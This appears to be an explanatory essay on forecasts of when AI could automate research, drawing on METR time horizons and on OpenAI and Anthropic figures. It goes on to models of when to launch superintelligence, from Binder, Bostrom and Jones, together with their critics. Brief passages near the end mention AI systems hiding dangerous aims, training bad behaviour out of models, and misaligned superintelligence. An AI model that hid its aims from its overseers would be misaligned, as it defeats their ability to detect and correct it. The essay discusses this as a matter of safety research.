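Part of the recent speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the post predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

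Another part may come from how the scale works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 started at the bottom of this range, so its successors' early gains look more impressive than they were.

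Measuring progress since early 2025 avoids this problem, because the best models' horizons already exceeded 30 minutes by then. The horizon rose 5.3-fold in the nine months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months. Reducing the later horizon by the full 20% lengthens the doubling time to 4.3 months. Four months is therefore a fair estimate of the recent doubling time, and it is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate.

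The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that would shift a forecast by about five months.

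METR distrusts any value above 16 hours because its suite has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of these and estimated the times for the rest. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents now fail very few. Critics had raised the same worry about earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where almost all of 2025's progress took place. It also argues that developers were training their models for the skills these tasks need.

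### From 16 hours to a year

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to a month takes 3.4 doublings, and going to a year takes 7. The table starts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 20 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (mid-2028) |
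| 196 days | 22 months (early 2028) | 45 months (late 2029) |

All of these dates fall within this decade, even at the slowest rate, which is why so many people find the trend persuasive. If the true horizon in March was above 16 hours, the dates would be earlier.

But an agent with a year-long horizon could not do a scientist's year of work, because it would complete only half of the year-long tasks in a suite like METR's. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, so the people in its comparison are like new employees who know nothing about the project. Someone familiar with the work might finish up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 16-hour task would take an insider 1.6 hours, and an agent whose horizon doubles every four months would need another 13 months to handle tasks that take the insider 16 hours.

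Real jobs are also messier than test tasks. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. A program can pass every test and still be too confusing to maintain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons rose exponentially in these areas too, but from very different levels. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. No one has measured a comparable horizon for running a biology laboratory.

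### Tasks inside OpenAI

Evidence from researchers' own work avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", by which the company means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

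The word "can" matters in that definition. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave newer figures, all of them the company's own estimates. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

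Whether this counts as fast progress depends on which level of reliability one tracks. If the tasks sit near the middle of each range, METR's formula gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely rose, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. They differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that because the curve has only two adjustable values, better results on hard tasks can flatten it and lower the estimated 80% horizon even if the agent has got no worse at easy ones. The 80% figures are especially rough, since the data cover only two ranges of task.

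In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts most weight on the 80% horizon, estimating it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes for Google. Extending METR's trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index would give a figure 33 times higher for OpenAI, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. METR's use of people who don't know the project could account for up to a tenfold difference. That still leaves at least a threefold gap, which messy work could plausibly explain.

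If Naam is right about the slow growth, forecasts that extend METR's line to research jobs are years too early. A 33-fold gap closes in 20 months with a doubling every four months, but takes eight years with a doubling every 19 months. His case is weaker if a 50% success rate is good enough. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful when a researcher can check its results in seconds, but it may be useless when checking takes as long as doing the work.

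OpenAI's figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, which hides some of the improvement. People also learn which tasks agents are good at, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may explain part of the rise.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, eleven times as much as in May. This heavy use doesn't prove that research is faster, because an agent workday measures running time and not scientific output, as Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* about an earlier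 figure.

OpenAI's measure of output has changed much less than use, which rose elevenfold. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate for the leading models is 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two indexes are comparable, OpenAI's progress was about 17% faster.

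At Anthropic's invitation, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company examining its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

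METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It also concluded, with little confidence, that no major obstacle would block further progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, employees had estimated that AI sped up their own work by as much as twelvefold, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

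Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Critics told Mother Jones (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026) that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain. METR itself points out that the baseline may also have been unusually slow.

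There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that outsiders could have missed it because the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, while the unreleased models showed a lasting change.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He took it as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. However, a twofold speed-up counts against the view that such a shortage would stop AI from helping at all.

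Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures are weaker evidence than an outside assessment would be.

### Choosing what to work on

Research also depends on choosing a good question and recognising a good answer. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested both abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that good engineering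 is not enough to produce good research.

METR found a similar weakness when it updated its time-horizon work with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on tasks with checkable answers, some abilities kept improving exponentially.

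OpenAI's researchers describe the same division of labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that they credited people with every main idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a few people at the company that sells the product, but the change within two months is notable. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

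### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics suits AI well, because a proof is either right or wrong and checking one needs no equipment. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, but that is much quicker than checking the argument.

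People have to check the other manuscripts, which OpenAI warned could contain errors. At a week each, one specialist would need almost 14 years to read all 722. So even in mathematics, AI can produce results faster than people can confirm them, unless a computer does the checking.

A computer can quickly test whether a program gives the right output, but not whether the program was worth writing. Fast automatic checks may explain why AI developers have made so much progress in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and an automatic check can provide thousands a day, while an experiment that takes three months can provide only four a year.

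Evidence from the laboratory sciences is thin. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Neither account makes clear how much of the discovery Claude would have made alone.

In the best-controlled laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks,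 but not by enough to rule out chance.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may understate what current ones could add. We can also learn little from it about experienced scientists, who already know how to handle cells and might gain more from help with planning or analysis. But it shows how good advice can fail to produce a working experiment when the person following it lacks practical skill.

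### Whether current methods can get there

Some researchers think the trend will not lead to full research automation because the underlying method is wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text contains too little information about this.

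He has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step and can't recover, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it would complete 1,000 steps correctly only 37% of the time, and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time.

The arithmetic is sound, but agents can often recover from errors by running their code, reading the error message and trying again. The error rate isn't fixed either. If an agent's failure rate were constant for each minute of human work within a task, the rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours would mean that this rate had fallen about 270-fold in three years. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, since most of the strong results come from mathematics and code.

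Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, has argued for many years that neural networks do poorly on problems unlike those in their training data. Solutions to open mathematical problems are the best evidence against this, because the answers could not have been in the training data. But a solution may combine familiar techniques, and choosing a new direction for a field could require a different ability. The failure of METR's test designs and the rejected papers in the Kirgis study both fit Marcus's view.

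They would also fit a simpler explanation, that developers have so far trained models mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check. In that case, judgement would improve once developers found a good way to reward it, perhaps by using experienced researchers' decisions as examples. If the method itself is at fault, progress on judgement should stay slow however much developers spend, but if the problem is a lack of suitable rewards, it could end quite suddenly. Repeating METR's test-design task with each new generation of models would help show which explanation is right, and would probably be better evidence about the date of full research automation than another doubling on tasks that a computer can mark.

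## Choosing a launch date when the risks are known

Suppose one of these forecasts has come true, and a developer has a system that can do the work of scientists and engineers. The developer still has to choose when to launch it. The simplest models of this choice assume that the developer knows all the risks exactly and that nobody else can launch first.

Such a model weighs launch risk, which falls as safety research goes on, against the background hazard, which is what people lose each year by waiting. It also has to put a value on success. If launch risk is p0 on the first day, its value after t years is

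p = p0 × e^(−rt)

Here r is the continuous rate of safety progress. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. In most of the examples below, launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

### Maximising humanity's chance of survival

Damon Binder proposed a very simple model in 2021. All that matters in it is whether humanity survives. While people wait, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster might wipe them out, with a probability of b per year. A successful launch ends this danger, because a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people at almost everything) could protect them. The chance that humanity comes through is then

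S = e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. At the best date the two effects cancel out, which happens when

r × p = b × (1 − p)

On the left is the chance of success that a year of safety work adds, and on the right is the chance that other disasters take away. Solving for p gives the acceptable launch risk:

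p* = b / (b + r)

Binder used a background hazard of 0.1% a year as an example. With r at 0.105, the acceptable risk is about 0.9%. Launch risk starts at 20% and takes 29 years to fall to that level. If the developer waited that long, humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 80% for an immediate launch.

Nobody knows the yearly extinction hazard, b, and both the acceptable risk and the wait depend heavily on it. If b is 1%, the acceptable risk rises to 8.7% and the wait shrinks to eight years. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In his model, launching eventually is also better than never launching, however dangerous the system is, because a constant hazard makes extinction certain in the long run. This assumes that only superintelligence can reduce the hazard. If vaccines or arms control could reduce it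 too, people would have more reason to wait.

Individual governments may accept more risk than humanity should. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, and so be willing to launch when the risk from launching is 8.7%, even though everyone else would be better off waiting until it fell to 0.9%. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger if it made the system safe enough for such a government to launch but not safe enough for humanity. The harm depends on what would have happened without publication, and in the model, further safety work would eventually have brought the risk down to 8.7% anyway.

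### Maximising the life expectancy of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest lives. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough nearly everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

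He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any launch risk below 97%. The figure is so high because this choice leaves out waiting. A patient who could have the operation next year, from a better surgeon, shouldn't accept a 90% risk today just because it beats never having the operation.

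The timing model brings waiting back in. Let m0 be a living person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and m1 the chance afterwards. Someone whose yearly chance of dying stays at m can expect to live another 1/m years, so Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1400. Life expectancy with a launch after t years is

E = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p) / m1

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date, a little more waiting gains as much as it loses:

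r × p / m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − p) / m1

The gains, on the left, are the safety work and the extra time that people live while waiting. The loss, on the right, comes from people who die before the launch. Solving for p gives

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

In the 20% case, the acceptable launch risk is 18.6%, and the wait is only eight months.

Bostrom's rule has almost the same form as Binder's. Dropping m1, which is tiny, changes the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2% and turns the formula into Binder's with m0 in place of b. So nearly all of the difference between eight months and 29 years comes from the background hazard, which is 2.5% a year for Bostrom and 0.1% for Binder. The hazards cover different losses, since Binder's model doesn't treat a person's death during the wait as a loss if humanity survives and people born later can still enjoy the benefits. Bostrom's model leaves out people born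 later and treats each such death as a loss of perhaps 1,400 years of life.

| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Chance that humanity comes through | 81% | 96% |
| Share of people now alive who live to see the launch | 98% | 48% |
| Average remaining life of people now alive | 1,120 years | 690 years |

The eight-month figure also depends on a simplification. A constant hazard of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifetime, but it overstates how many people die early. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At a hazard of 0.8%, the acceptable risk falls to about 6% and the wait grows to about 11 years. Because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, the best wait would be somewhat shorter, but it would still be years.

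The benefits could also be smaller than he assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 6.4% and the wait again about 11 years. A delay between the launch and the cures matters much less. If drug trials and other bottlenecks meant that treatments always came ten years after the launch, the wait would be nine months instead of eight. People would lose fewer years of life for each year of waiting, but a successful launch would also be worth less, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

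### Why very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch

The rate of safety progress affects both the acceptable risk and the time needed to reach it. The table applies Bostrom's rule to three starting risks. The last column uses Binder's rule, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Fall in launch risk each year | Acceptable risk (Bostrom) | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% | Wait from 20% (Binder) |
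|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years | 79 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

If safety work removes only 0.1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves almost nothing, and people keep dying in the meantime. If it removes 99%, the risk is very low within about a year, and waiting longer gains little. Long waits make sense at rates in between, where reducing the risk takes years but the reduction is worth the delay. The same pattern appears under Binder's rule, but the longest waits are much longer.

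The web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out in the comments that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years.

Some of these results are hard to accept. With a 50% risk that launching kills everyone and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch today. This result depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

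A rule that counts only living people can lead to a launch because it sets a level of risk at which to launch, not a fixed delay. After a year of safety work the risk is closer to that level, so the remaining wait is shorter. One commenter overlooked this and argued that the rule could never lead to a launch, since a three-year wait now would mean another three-year wait next year. According to Bostrom, delay could more realistically become permanent if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, because each new group of them may prefer to wait a few more decades.

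### Discounting, quality of life, risk aversion and the worst-off

Bostrom tests his result under other assumptions about what people value. Discounting the future delays the launch, because most of the benefit is centuries away while the danger is immediate. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait in the 20% case from eight months to 2.6 years.

Better lives after the launch, by contrast, favor launching sooner. If life would be twice as good, and the discount rate is still 3%, the developer should launch at once. But if launch risk falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34%. Above that, the gain from another year of safety work, which makes people more likely to reach that future, outweighs the loss from deaths and discounting during the year.

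People may also be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this caution with a curve on which each extra year of life adds a little less value than the last, and he bases its shape on studies of how patients value time. Combining this curve with the previous two assumptions brings the wait back up to 1.1 years.

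Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait. Bostrom gives no figure for how much earlier the launch should be, but his basic formula shows how far people's interests differ. In the 20% case, someone with 60 years left should want to wait four years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately and would gain from doing so even at a launch risk of 48%.

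One view of a fair lifespan, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, leads to the opposite conclusion. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. Young people then have the most to lose, since a failed launch could take away years that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that old age seems to add little mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show whether anyone would value their thousandth year as much.

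### When AI makes people richer instead of longer-lived

Bostrom's high thresholds come mainly from longer life. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) begins with a case in which AI's only benefit is higher incomes. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a summary for non-economists, explains that people in this case choose how long to leave AI switched on. While it is on, incomes grow unusually fast, but humanity risks extinction every year. Once they switch it off, both the growth and the risk stop.

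In Jones's main example, incomes grow by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. Another year with AI is worth having as long as 10% more income is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. That stops being true when a year of life is worth ten times a year's income. Jones starts from a value of six times. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra income matters less to them while being alive matters as much as ever. How fast it rises depends on the utility curve, which relates well-being u to consumption c:

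u = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The constant ū sets the value of being alive at all, and γ sets how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 1, the curve is logarithmic, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Time with AI switched on | Income at the end, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction accepted |
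|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

A modest disagreement about the value of money changes the acceptable risk from one in three to one in fifty. If γ is above 1, even unlimited wealth can't justify a large gamble. By the same formula, a single launch that made everyone infinitely rich would be worth a risk of at most one in seven if γ is 2, and one in thirteen if γ is 3. Houlden extended the model to include growth without AI, which generally shortens how long people should leave AI on.

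Longer life changes the result, because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra income. If each year of life counts equally, a launch that doubled everyone's remaining years and left incomes unchanged would be worth any risk below 50%. In Jones's model, too, the acceptable risk is far higher once AI reduces mortality. People who advise caution and people who advise boldness therefore disagree partly about what AI will do for medicine. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth should accept a risk of a few per cent at most, unless they think extra money keeps nearly all its value as people get richer.

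### Whether future generations count

Bostrom made the best-known case for patience in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He counted everyone who might ever live, including the enormous populations that could one day settle other star systems, so each year of delay wastes a vast number of possible lives. But the usable future may last billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose no more than about 1% of it, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. On this view, the deaths and lost years during a wait hardly matter, and the main reason not to wait is that some other disaster might come first, which leads back to Binder's rule.

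The 2026 paper takes a "person-affecting" view, meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom says so and leaves the other analysis for future work. Many of the comments under the web version attack this choice. One critic compared it to asking what someone should do if they want to live and don't mind killing others. The same critic argued that, by this reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose medieval alchemists had found an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of wiping out humanity. They should have used it, according to the paper's comparison between launching now and never launching, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, more than they could otherwise expect.

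Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his whole moral position. He thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", his term for making decisions by giving several moral theories a say. He also argued that voters and governments are closer to this view than to the one in *Astronomical Waste*, because they spend much more on amenities for current citizens than on managing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic suggested that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone already alive went on to lead a happy life.

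A study by Schubert and colleagues, cited by another commenter, found that people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way, but that many more did when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences. People's concern for future generations seems to be real but easy to overlook, which doesn't fit either extreme very well.

Others reject giving great weight to the distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces that idea to Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and disputes that AI needs different principles from housing policy, medicine or war. A commenter defending Bostrom wrote that there could be more than 10^23 future people, so counting each of them would make everyone now alive negligible by comparison.

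Someone who finds both extremes implausible can combine the two rules. Suppose a safe launch is worth as much for all future generations together as it would be for the people now alive if all of them lived to see it. In the 20% case, the best wait is then about six and a half years, and the acceptable risk is 10%. If future generations count ten times as much, the best wait is 21 years and the acceptable risk is about 2%. Giving future generations even a small weight therefore lengthens the best wait from months to years.

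The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model reached a similar result in another way. Waiting eight months instead of launching at once adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so people can wait well beyond the best date and lose little life expectancy. The reader calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations would wait 11 years. By then launch risk would have fallen to about 6%, and people now alive could still expect to live more than a thousand years. If they gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom's table covers. This is probably the most useful of the published criticisms, because it requires only some willingness to make sacrifices for future people and doesn't depend on settling how much they matter.

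### What people want, and who decides

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Bostrom measures people's interests too narrowly even if only living people count. People also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of extinction that he had put off. But people now alive have this wish, so a full person-affecting analysis would have to include it, and including it would favour a longer wait.

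In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström doubts that the average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Kulveit had made a related point, that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's ability to refuse the operation. Bostrom told him that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, much as a doctor explains the odds and the patient decides. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that a favourable result doesn't give a developer the right to launch.

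Häggström also worries that policymakers will take the results as advice. In one passage, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the other analysis for later. Häggström calls this passage a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless policy based on his results. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But he calls the surgery comparison appropriate without adding that this is true only if future people don't count. Surgery endangers one consenting patient, while a failed launch would kill people who had refused and prevent anyone from being born later.

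Another objection arose from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom notes that launch risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In his basic model, an 18.6% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 18.6% of people, or about 1.5 billion. One reader argued that the certain deaths would be less bad, since humanity would survive, yet nearly everyone would find them horrifying. Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. He also said that choosing who dies at random would give everyone an equal chance but still lead to extremely unequal outcomes. Both replies rely on moral principles that his life-expectancy model doesn't include, which is another reason not to take an acceptable level of risk directly from its tables.

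Averaging also obscures unequal benefits in the model. Suppose only a tenth of people received the treatments. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the rule would set the launch at a risk of 14.8%, after less than three years. The other nine-tenths would face that risk without any gain in life expectancy.

Failure could also be worse than death. One commenter expects that a near miss at alignment could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If failure were as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk would halve to 9.3%, and the wait would grow from eight months to about seven years. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than his figures for extinction suggest.

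Several readers asked why Bostrom treats superintelligence as the only way to live much longer. Slower medical research might also extend lives, and cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, might let some people wait. Bostrom agrees that either would justify a longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. If medicine halved the death rate without superintelligence, the acceptable risk under his formula would fall to 10% and the wait would lengthen to six and a half years. If medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, people who cared only about the length of their lives would have no reason to launch while any risk remained.

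## How the difficulty of making a system safe changes the date

The threshold rules assume that launch risk falls by the same proportion every year, whether or not the system exists yet and however much safety work people have already done. This is their weakest assumption, because the rate of safety progress depends on what researchers can study, how far they can divide up the work, and how much of it AI can do for them.

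Until the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. For example, a weak system can't hide a dangerous aim convincingly, so researchers can't properly use it to test a method for detecting hidden aims.

Some research has to be done in order, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, so a team could make roughly 150 attempts in two days, or about 30 per agent, one after another. If the bad behaviour had appeared only in week-long runs, 30 successive attempts would have taken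 seven months. More agents could have tried more ideas at once but couldn't have shortened the sequence.

As in other research, AI helps most with safety work whose results are easy to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as judging what an experiment on a weak system implies about a stronger one. Experts agree on what counts as success in crisp tasks but often not in fuzzy ones. Alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, since nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm. AI may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety.

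### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom replaces the constant rate of progress with one that changes over time. Progress is moderate until capability, the point at which someone could deploy the system. Researchers can then test the real system under controlled conditions, correct the faults they find, and use the system to help with the research, so progress is very fast for a few months and fast for about another year. Once researchers have solved the easier problems, progress becomes moderate again and finally very slow.

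The table shows one of his scenarios, in which the system is ready today. The acceptable risk comes from applying his basic rule to each rate, and the last column is for a launch risk that starts at 20%.

| Phase after capability | Length | Fall in launch risk each year | Acceptable launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 3.6 months | 70% | 2% | 13.9% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 8% | 10.5% |
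| Moderate | 5 years | 5% | 32% | 8.1% |
| Very slow | No limit | 2% | 54% | Keeps falling slowly |

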